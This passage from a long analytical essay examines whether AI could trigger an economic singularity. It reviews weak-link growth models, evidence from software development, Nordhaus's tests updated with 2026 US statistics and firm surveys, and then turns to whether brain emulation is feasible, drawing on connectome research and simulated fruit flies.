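The slow simulation's projected income gain by 2060 fell from 19 per cent in January to 13 per cent in March. In slides from May 2026, Jones puts it at 15 per cent, and growth in the fast scenario now reaches 13 per cent by 2040. The qualitative results have stayed the same.

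Jones still worries about AI. He argues that weak links slow its benefits but may speed up its harms, since breaking one link can be enough to ruin a chain. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering might add little to growth and still help someone hack a virology lab.

### Writing code and shipping it

Weak links should be easiest to observe in software development, since AI has changed coding more than almost any other work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and matched their work to records of their AI use. They compared developers who took up AI tools with similar ones who had not. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40 per cent. Adding interactive coding agents brought the cumulative rise to 140 per cent, and adding autonomous agents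 brought it to 180 per cent.

Much less of this reached users. MIT Sloan gives the corresponding gains as 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. Quartz (2026) reports that the latest tools produced 741 per cent more lines of code but only 20 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in four large app marketplaces rose moderately, but total usage did not rise. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25.

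That estimate is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti chose from quite different evidence, which makes a low σ more credible. But the estimate reflects how developers work now, with people still checking and approving what AI writes. Elasticities tend to be higher in the long run, after firms have had time to reorganize, and AI can take over some of the checking. Flat usage may be harder to change, because people have only so many hours to spend on apps and better coding agents don't give them more.

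### Quiggin and the demand for computing

Another way to test the argument is to look at spending on computing. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) asks whether demand for computing will grow fast enough to offset its falling price. That depends on the elasticity of demand, here the percentage rise in use that follows a 1 per cent fall in price. If it is above 1, total spending on computing rises as the price falls, and AI could grow until it takes over the economy. If it is below 1, computing's share of the economy shrinks. Quiggin says the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant.

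Small differences in elasticity around 1 have large effects when prices fall far enough. Suppose computing takes 3 per cent of spending and its price falls a millionfold, with the rest of the economy unchanged. Its share rises to about 11 per cent if the elasticity is 1.1, but falls to about 0.8 per cent if it is 0.9. For an input this small, the elasticity of demand is nearly equal to σ, so Quiggin and Jones are asking much the same question. Nordhaus asked it too when he argued that an economic singularity depends on how easily information replaces other inputs.

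Quiggin leans towards the view that AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely alone. In that case, most of the money now going into giant data centres would be lost, though he says nobody can tell for sure. He published this alongside his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, in which he complained that a book from America took six weeks to reach him, as long as it would have taken to reach his great-grandfather, while anyone could download shelves of books in minutes. The slow delivery illustrates a weak link, but buying an e-book can avoid it. People often get past a bottleneck by doing without the task, and a model with a fixed list of essential tasks can leave this out.

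### How fast the weak links could go

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept that weak links exist, but dispute the assumption that firms will remove them at close to the historical pace.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objected to the January version of the paper. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves all tasks at once, whereas real companies would aim their research at whichever bottleneck is costing them most. This is plausible, since companies profit most from fixing weak links. But they had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, so the historical rate already includes its effect. The objection holds only if AI also makes it easier to aim research well or to act on the results.

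Coey makes that claim too. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and explore possibilities more efficiently, which would raise λ. It may also act as a digital workforce that grows as fast as companies invest in it, easing the shortage of slow-growing human labour. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, because it groups AI research with all other research. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

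Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, attributes the disagreement to different expectations about robots. He expects general-purpose robots to match human workers by about 2030, and economic growth to reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. He argues that once machines can do all the labour that growth requires, σ will no longer matter much, because the remaining weak links will be constraints such as energy supply. He also notes that the paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

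McCluskey is right that everything changes if machines can do all the work. Trammell and Korinek's survey similarly found that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. McCluskey's date is harder to accept. He relies partly on METR's finding that AI completes ever longer tasks and claims that the pattern extends to physical work, but METR measured software tasks. The energy limits he describes are weak links too, and he doesn't show that they would permit growth of 30 per cent.

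*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the kind Coey wanted. The model divides research into sectors that help one another. For instance, better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips help researchers develop better software. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

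Feedback loops that are each too weak to make growth accelerate can do so together. Suppose that software progress has an elasticity of 0.6 with respect to existing software and 0.5 with respect to chips, and that chip progress has an elasticity of 0.6 with respect to existing chips and 0.5 with respect to software. If chips never improve, software has an r of 0.6 and its growth slows. If software and chips improve in step, the elasticities add up to an r of 1.1, and growth is hyperbolic. An economist who measures one industry at a time, as Bloom and colleagues did for chips and crops, could therefore find diminishing returns in each and miss explosive growth in the combined system.

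In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and 5 per cent of other research produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if machines take over tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation takes some 40 years to reach a singularity. Much of the gap arises because Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from decades of automation in American industry, while Davidson and colleagues extrapolate from the recent pace of AI.

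The six-year result also starts from fully automated software research, which is a demanding condition. The developers in the Demirer study had autonomous agents and still released only 30 per cent more software. AI laboratories also have weak links, including the chips they need for experiments. If σ is low, then even with 95 per cent of their research automated, the remaining 5 per cent would still largely determine how fast it progressed.

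## What economic data show about an approaching singularity

If weak links are overcome one at a time, an economic singularity should show up in official statistics well before it arrives. In a 2015 paper, Nordhaus identified the early signs and looked for them in American data. He concluded that a singularity was not near, and kept that conclusion in the 2021 journal version. Newer figures are available for most of his tests, and not all of them support his conclusion.

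### Two routes to faster growth

Nordhaus considered two ways in which cheaper computing could speed up growth across the whole economy. The demand route works through a shift in what people buy. Consumption growth is the average growth of different goods, weighted by spending on each. Suppose information goods, such as software and streamed films, improve by 10 per cent a year and everything else by 1 per cent. If information goods make up a tenth of spending, consumption grows by 1.9 per cent a year. If they make up nine tenths, it grows by 9.1 per cent. Growth accelerates if spending shifts towards information goods as they get cheaper, which requires an elasticity of substitution above 1 between them and other goods. Nordhaus concluded that the elasticity is not that high. Even if it were, growth in this example could not exceed 10 per cent, the rate at which information goods improve.

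The supply route has no such ceiling. Here firms replace workers with information capital, meaning computers and software, and the economy can build computers much faster than it can raise workers. With a fixed workforce:

output growth = capital's share of income × (improvement in machines + growth in the number of machines)

Suppose machines improve by 10 per cent a year and their number grows as fast as output. Output then grows by 5 per cent a year if capital's share of income is one third, 20 per cent if it is two thirds, and 90 per cent if it is nine tenths. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, capital's share rises as machines get cheaper.

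The economist Robin Hanson discussed one of Nordhaus's simulations of this route in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. In the simulation, machines improve by 10 per cent a year, the elasticity is 1.25, and growth keeps rising although the pace of innovation stays constant. The process is slow because, at that elasticity, effective machinery per worker has to increase 32-fold to double the ratio of capital's income to labour's, which would take 36 years through better machines alone. Hanson also pointed out that the best estimates put the real elasticity below 1. In that case, capital's share falls as machines improve, unless they also take over new tasks, and a singularity could not arrive by the supply route. He added that Nordhaus's is far from the only possible model of a singularity.

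### Nordhaus's tests and the latest figures

Nordhaus derived six tests from the supply route. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of his paper, gives the results:

| Measure | What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slowing |
| Capital's share of income | Heads for 100 per cent | Rising by about half a point a year |
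| Price of capital goods | Falls fast | Falling slowly, apart from computers |
| Capital relative to output | Rises | Falling slowly |
| Information's share of capital | Heads for 100 per cent | Rising, but over a century from dominance |
| Wages | Growth speeds up | Slowing |

Four of the six tests failed. The two shares were moving in the right direction, but so slowly that a singularity would be about a century away.

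Productivity growth is no longer such clear evidence against a singularity. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American business outside farming grew by 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019 and has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since. The slowdown that Nordhaus observed has ended, but growth has only returned to about its average since 1947, which is 2.2 per cent. The bureau's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that total factor productivity grew by 0.6 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019 and 1.0 per cent from 2019 to 2025, still below the 1.3 per cent of the early 2000s. Its growth slowed from 1.5 per cent in 2024 to 0.8 per cent in 2025, whereas an approaching singularity should make it speed up.

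Capital's share has moved much further. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, puts workers' share of output at 63.9 per cent in early 2000. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7 per cent, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports as the lowest since its series began in 1947. The rest, which goes to the owners of businesses and property, rose from 36.1 to 47.3 per cent, or 0.42 percentage points a year, close to the rate Nordhaus found. At that rate, it would reach 100 per cent around 2150. Nordhaus's model implies an S-shaped curve, however, and fitting one to the same two points gives capital two thirds of income in the early 2070s and nine tenths in the late 2150s.

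These dates depend heavily on where the trend line starts. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts that share at 53.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and one percentage point lower two quarters later. If that pace continued, capital's share would reach 100 per cent by about 2053, but six months is too short a period to establish a trend.

Information capital probably doesn't explain the rise in capital's share either. With that share at 47 per cent, the formula above gives output growth of about 9 per cent a year, but business output grew by only 2.6 per cent. Most capital is improving by far less than 10 per cent a year, and capital's measured share also rises when firms make higher profits. The timing doesn't fit AI either. The Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates the start of the decline in workers' share to 2001, according to EconoTimes'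 *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg, for *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), that the productivity gains behind the record profits largely came before the AI boom.

The price of capital goods falls slowly because computers are only a small part of them. If computers make up a tenth of all capital and get 20 per cent cheaper every year, they lower the average price by 2 per cent a year. The quantity of computing is changing faster. Roytburg reports that net American imports of large computers, the trade category that includes AI servers, were about $50 billion a year until 2023 and had reached an annual rate of $450 billion by the summer of 2026. Since the price of a given amount of computing has been falling, the amount imported must have risen more than ninefold.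 One would expect spending to rise while the price falls in Quiggin's scenario where AI takes over the economy, but also for a few years in a speculative building boom that later collapses.

The result for capital relative to output depends on how one measures capital. Nordhaus found that the stock of capital was slowly falling relative to output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead measures the services that capital provides, which gives more weight to assets that wear out quickly, such as computers. On that measure, capital rose relative to output by about 0.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2007 and by 0.3 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019, so the economy passed the test. Since 2019 capital and output have grown at almost the same rate, so the economy looked more like Nordhaus's model in the 1990s than it has during the AI boom.

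Investment in information is growing quickly, but its share of total capital growth is not. Software investment rose by 11.1 per cent a year from 2019 to 2024, faster than investment in any other type of asset, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Software and information equipment together contributed about 1.1 percentage points of the 2.7 per cent growth in capital in 2024, compared with about 1.3 points of 3.0 per cent in 2019. Software's contribution held steady while information equipment's shrank. These figures end before most of the rush to import AI servers, so the result of this test is the most likely to change with new data.

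Wages are still not growing fast enough to suggest an approaching singularity. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hourly pay after inflation rose by 2.2 per cent in 2024, 1.4 per cent in 2025 and 0.7 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. But this test depends heavily on the model. Nordhaus expected wages to soar because each worker would have ever more machinery to work with. If machines could replace workers entirely, wages might stagnate or fall on the way to a singularity, so slow pay growth is weak evidence either way.

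### What AI has added so far

Economy-wide figures mix AI with everything else that affects growth, so some economists have asked firms directly. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They used existing panels, mostly run by central banks. About 69 per cent of firms used AI, but 89 per cent of executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90 per cent reported no effect on employment. The executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

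The executives expected AI to raise productivity more over the next three years, by 1.4 per cent on average and by 2.25 per cent in the United States. The American figure would add about 0.75 percentage points a year, raising annual productivity growth from a little over 2 per cent to about 3 per cent. That would be very good growth, but far short of a singularity. Executives should know what AI has done at their own firms, but they have no special insight into what the next models will be able to do. The survey also misses firms that do not exist yet, which may be the ones that build their whole business around AI.

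A survey of 734 executives by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) suggests that part of AI's effect on productivity is delayed. They found that adoption was widespread but shallow, consisting mostly of subscriptions. They also found a productivity paradox, in which measured gains lag behind adoption, as with earlier general-purpose technologies. They think the likely reason is that the extra revenue takes time to arrive. An earlier version of the study, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, reported productivity gains that were largest in finance and high-skill services, and that executives expected to strengthen in 2026.

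In the best-known low forecast, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity in the United States by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. He uses Hulten's theorem, under which a small improvement in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by that part's share of the economy times the cost saving there. He estimates that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within a decade, and that automation would cut the cost of the automated tasks by about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying the three gives 0.66 per cent.

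Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel responded to Acemoglu in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024). They used his framework but chose the inputs from their own reading of the evidence, and estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth, with a median of 0.68. Acemoglu's estimate covers a decade, and when converted to a yearly rate it matches the bottom of their range and is about a tenth of their median. Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with electricity and computers, and got 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. Yotzov and colleagues cite a higher estimate, by Briggs and Kodnani (2023), of 1.5 points a year for ten years.

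Aghion and Bunel's estimate seems more plausible than Acemoglu's, because his inputs describe AI as it was in about 2023 and AI has become much more capable since. But even the highest of these estimates would only bring American productivity growth to about 4 per cent. The method could not have produced a forecast of a singularity, whatever the evidence, because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes and the calculation treats the share of tasks affected and the saving on each as fixed. Under the singularity hypothesis, both keep rising as AI improves itself. Acemoglu also left out AI's possible effects on scientific research, where a feedback loop would start.

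### How much warning to expect

Conversable Economist suggests that it may have taken all the great inventions of the past 150 years just to keep American incomes growing at a steady 2 per cent. AI could then be the next of these inventions, and growth would have slowed without it.

In work going back to 2000, Hanson instead divided history into growth modes, long periods of roughly steady growth separated by abrupt jumps. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, about every 900 years after the arrival of farming, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. These figures are for total output, including population growth, so they are not comparable with the 2 per cent. Farming sped growth up by a factor of roughly 250 and industry by a factor of 60. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months.

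On this view, 150 years of steady growth are normal in the middle of a mode and provide little evidence about when it will end. An economist in 1700 could have cited several thousand years of slow growth as evidence that nothing like the industrial revolution was coming. But Hanson has only two jumps to generalize from, his earliest figures rely on rough guesses about prehistoric populations, and the pattern gives no reason to think that AI in particular will bring the next jump.

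One commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?* argued that the recent past deserves more weight because acceleration tends to persist. An economy that is not accelerating now will therefore probably not start soon, and the commenter guessed that this delays a singularity by at least 20 to 40 years. The discussion also includes the fair criticism that Nordhaus's tests use a short run of data and a model with strong assumptions about how technology changes.

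The lack of a signal in economic data is stronger evidence against some kinds of singularity than others. In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, growth is above 6 per cent by 2030, so each year of ordinary growth before then counts heavily against it. An intelligence explosion inside a laboratory is much harder to rule out with these data. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as doing well on AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that most valuable work requires. Progress in narrow abilities could accelerate while the rest of the economy carried on as before.

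Even an effect on the wider economy could go unnoticed until late. Suppose AI services make up 0.1 per cent of the economy and double every year. They add 0.1 points to growth in the first year, 0.2 in the second and 0.8 in the fourth. American productivity growth has moved between 2.0 and 3.2 per cent in recent years, so hardly anyone would notice these early additions. AI then adds 3.2 points in the sixth year and 6.4 in the seventh, when the effect would be unmistakable. Delays and revisions in official statistics would shorten the warning further. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated annualized productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.6 per cent, then raised the figure to 4.9 about a month later. Its detailed figures on the kinds of capital firms use take longer, and those for 2024 appeared in March 2026.

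## Whether the brain can be copied or computed

All these economic arguments assume that machines will be able to do the work of human minds, which some neuroscientists and philosophers doubt. Chalmers defended the assumption partly by appealing to whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain in a computer. Critics reply that the brain is too complicated for anyone to understand soon, too complicated to copy, or not a computation at all, so that no program could do what it does. These objections are independent, so someone could think the brain is an ordinary computer and still expect nobody to copy one this century.

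### The complexity brake

The best-known argument from the brain's complexity comes from Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. Their essay *The Singularity Isn't Near* appeared in MIT Technology Review in October 2011 and disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045. In the reconstruction by AI Impacts, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, it runs roughly as follows:

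1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. That software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a duplicate of a brain, or from engineers who build something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists will not understand the brain well enough by 2045.
4. Nobody will duplicate a brain by 2045, because a scan is little use without knowing how the scanned parts behave.
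5. Engineers will not build an equivalent from scratch by 2045, because AI research advances slowly and irregularly.
6. Therefore there will be no human-level AI by 2045.

Allen and Greaves supported the third step with what they called the complexity brake. As scientists look deeper into a natural system, they usually need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further advance takes longer. The brain is an extreme case. In a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they write that a computer has billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their conclusion that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". They supported the fourth step by analogy with a bird, arguing that a complete diagram of its anatomy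 would not be enough to simulate its flight. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also discusses this analogy.

The biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb made a similar argument in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (Loeb, 2015), comparing brain science to astronomy. Rockets improved quickly in the twentieth century, but astronomers expanded the known universe even faster, so the share of it within reach shrank. In the same way, engineers can now put as many transistors on a chip as there are neurons in a brain, but neuroscientists have meanwhile learned that one neuron does far more than one transistor.

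Kurzweil replied within a week, in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He called the brake an example of "scientist's pessimism", in which researchers absorbed in today's difficulties underestimate how fast their tools improve. He pointed out that scientists had sequenced only 1 per cent of the genome halfway through the 15-year Human Genome Project. But the amount was doubling every year, and seven doublings take 1 per cent past 100. Against the fifth step, he cited a standard planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a further factor of about 43,000.

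Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design is much simpler than it looks. The human genome has about three billion letters, or some 800 million bytes of data. Much of it repeats, and he estimated that it compresses to about 50 million bytes, less than many ordinary computer programs. He concluded that the brain must consist largely of a few patterns repeated many times.

The genome argument is only half right because it leaves out everything a person learns, as well as the machinery of the cell and embryo that carries out the genetic instructions. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. Fifty million bytes cannot specify them one by one, so chance and experience must determine most of them. The argument is therefore encouraging for engineers who want to build a machine that learns, but it doesn't help anyone copy a particular adult's brain.

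AI Impacts objects that Allen and Greaves describe progress only in qualitative terms, so readers can't tell from their essay whether progress will be too slow to meet a given date. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Kurzweil's reply. Sequencing a genome is a task of known size, but nobody knows what fraction of the brain scientists understand today, so nobody can say how many doublings remain.

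Cannon (2011) objected in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that a singularity does not depend on understanding, because scanning lets people model systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had denied this in the fourth step of their argument. Research on brain emulation now provides some evidence about who was right.

### The three tasks of brain emulation

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces the original's outputs by any method, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up an answer.

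Emulating a brain involves recording the activity of neurons in a living brain, mapping the wiring of a dead one, and building a working model from both sets of data. The wiring map is called a connectome. The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from their online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Best recording of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
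| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete | About half the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of about 440 | About 1 million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre of over a million | Tiny samples in patients |

Mapping has advanced fastest. Researchers preserve a brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with electron microscopes, and trace each neuron from one slice to the next. The first worm connectome took about 15 years of work, much of it with coloured pens on printed photographs, and cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. AI now does most of the tracing, and recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron.

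At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would still cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Max Schons, who led the project behind the report, thinks the price will fall much further. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, he recalls that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that checking a mouse connectome by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. He now thinks about five years and $100 million would be enough, because researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size and photograph it with ordinary light, mark each neuron with its own combination of proteins, and leave more of the checking to AI. That works out to about $1.40 per neuron, and at that rate a human brain would cost some $120 billion. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain for $100 million, but mapping seems to be a problem that money and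 engineering can solve.

Recording is much harder, because the animal has to stay alive. No method has captured more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any species at once. The usual technique makes active neurons glow and films them, typically at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to catch many individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which most neurons signal. Recordings last minutes or hours, often with the animal's head clamped in place. Schons puts the best rate at 20 million measurements a second, from filming a million neurons 20 times a second. The rate needed, with every neuron sampled 200 times a second, would be 14 billion for a mouse, 700 times as many, and 17.2 trillion for a human, 860,000 times as many. Light also reaches only a short way into tissue, and electrodes damage what they pass through, so Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording in large brains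 to stay incomplete for the foreseeable future.

A model of a human brain would therefore have to infer what most neurons do from their shape, wiring and chemistry, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. This has proved hard even for the worm. Biologists have had its wiring since 1986, and the volunteer project OpenWorm has been building a digital worm since 2011, but nobody has yet emulated all 300 neurons. One of the most detailed models covers 136 neurons and reproduces a zigzag crawl towards food. When researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the response across more than 23,000 pairs, signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch.

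Schons answers critics who cite the worm by saying that it is hard to record. It twists constantly, its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and tracking software loses the neurons. That explains the delay, but Allen and Greaves's fourth step has held up rather well, because for forty years a nearly complete diagram was not enough.

### How much computing power a brain needs

Kurzweil's predictions depended on an estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. In 2002 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in about twenty years. A leading graphics card of 2022 cost $1,600 and did about 8 × 10^13 standard-precision operations a second, so his forecast was too high by a factor of a few hundred. The error is smaller if one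 counts the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

Other estimates vary enormously because they are for different tasks. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities by any method, and thought 10^15 operations a second more likely than not to be enough. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to copy the brain's workings, which depended on the level of detail copied.

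| Estimate | What the computer has to do | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Match human abilities by any method | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Kurzweil | Update every connection 200 times a second | 2 × 10^16 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Model neurons as simple spiking units | 10^18 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | Run a human-scale brain model | 10^19 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Model the electrical behaviour inside each neuron | 10^22 |

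Even for the mouse, estimates in two versions of Zanichelli and colleagues' report differ by a factor of 50 to 100. But raw speed is no longer the main obstacle at any level except the last. A data centre with 100,000 of the AI chips that companies were installing in 2024 can do about 10^20 low-precision operations a second. Schons says the chips would spend most of their time moving data in and out of memory.

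Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed. They had no map of a human brain's connections, so they guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers' brains, and they gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. With wiring this sparse and approximate, the simulation would not be expected to think, even though it has as many neurons as a human brain.

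### The Human Brain Project

The largest attempt to simulate a human brain ran into the same shortage of data. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED audience that his team could build a human brain in ten years. The European Commission chose his Human Brain Project as a flagship in 2013 and planned to spend about €1 billion on it over a decade. By the following summer, hundreds of neuroscientists had signed an open letter of protest. Many of them thought too little was known about the brain's parts to start simulating the whole.

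A 2015 review criticized the Human Brain Project's management. Markram lost control of the project, and its new leaders turned towards brain atlases, shared databases and specialized computers. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million and producing thousands of papers and some widely used tools, but no simulated human brain. Markram's own group had published its most detailed model in 2015, a piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. The group had worked out most of the wiring from statistical rules.

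The project is good evidence against Markram's timetable, and a reason to discount confident dates from people who are raising money. It is weaker evidence about whether emulation is possible, because it changed course after two years and never had a connectome of any mammal.

### What the simulated flies do

The fruit fly is a better test because scientists now have a complete wiring diagram of its brain. In 2024 a group at Berkeley turned this diagram into a network of simple model neurons. In the model, simulated sugar signals activated the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming.

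In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body and released a video of the fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* presented it as a brain emulation whose own circuits drove several behaviours. The company's account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a much more limited system. A handful of the model's neurons controlled direction and speed, while separate software, trained to imitate walking flies, moved the legs. Engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron affected the body. The visual system ran, but Eon Systems calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on behaviour. Learning, hunger and hormones were largely missing.

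Two weeks later Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, showed why the trained software matters. Her team attached a worm's connectome to a fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train a link between them, as The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes. The fly walked, and because worms have no legs, the walking must have come from the training. The same problem affects other work that uses a connectome as the starting structure for a trained controller, such as *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026). Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the brain emulation report, told The Transmitter that it was fair to say Eon's fly is not a full copy.

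After scientists released the male fly's connectome in September, people posted videos of it playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. For *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the code behind several of these videos and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained on a single track and hardly used its eyes.

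Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, removed the training. They built a network of 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly, kept every setting from the Berkeley model, and put the network in a virtual body. The fly had to find 32 odour sources in nine walled arenas, and it reached 95 per cent of them. When they shuffled the wiring but kept the number and type of each neuron's connections, it reached only 18 per cent. A random walk at the same speed reached about 7 per cent. The wiring therefore helped the fly find the odours, which the Eon video could not show.

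The simulated brain supplies only the strength and sign of the response, which tell the fly whether to approach or avoid the smell. A rule that Minnick and colleagues wrote by hand compares the odour on the left and right and computes the turn. In a separate test with three odour sources, they deleted the mushroom body, a region that flies use to learn about smells, and the fly found none of them. When they then fixed the approach signal at a constant value, the fly found all three, so one well-chosen number could replace the deleted region for this task.

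The team also tested the model on 15 pathways whose function biologists already know, and seven behaved as the team had specified beforehand. The escape reflex failed at its last step because the connectome records only chemical connections, and in a real fly an electrical one helps carry the signal. The reflex worked once the team added that connection by hand. Any odour activated 68 per cent of the model's smell-memory neurons, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a live fly, until the team cut the strength of one class of connections to 15 per cent.

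The simulated fly's learning had a similar flaw. When the team weakened certain connections to mimic punishment, the fly began to avoid an odour it had liked. But in the unadjusted network this happened even if the odour was absent during the punishment, so the fly had not learned to associate the two. With the connections adjusted, it learned only when the odour and the punishment came together, as a real fly does.

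Work on the body is catching up. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, describes a digital fly that researchers at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia presented in November. The model links the fly's connectome to each of its 96 leg muscles and to thousands of sensory bristles. When the team prompted the digital fly to turn, the neurons that carry commands from the brain became active in patterns like those in live flies.

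The 2026 simulations reproduce only part of what a fly does: some reflexes, a choice between approaching and avoiding a smell, and, after adjustment, one simple kind of learning. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, which Paul Allen co-founded, reported that scientists expect full emulations of flies and zebrafish larvae in three to eight years, and of a human brain in a few decades. If emulation is the route, Allen could still be right about 2045.

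### Understanding a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording designed a test that separates copying from understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers understand completely. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, traced its wiring and built an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

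They removed each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to small parts of a brain. A little under half the removals made no difference, and nearly as many stopped all three games. The rest stopped only one or two. A careless researcher could conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong, when it actually performed a basic operation that only that game needed. They also looked for transistors that responded to the brightness of the screen, for rhythms in overall activity, and for signals flowing between regions. They found many of each, but none of these findings showed that the chip works by fetching instructions from memory and carrying them out one by one.

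This result supports Allen and Greaves on understanding. Jonas and Kording had complete data on a chip far simpler than a worm, and the methods still failed, so more data would not have helped. The methods might work better on a brain, which is not organized around a central clock and has specialized regions. Still, their failure on a chip whose workings are known is a reason to trust them less when they are applied to the brain.

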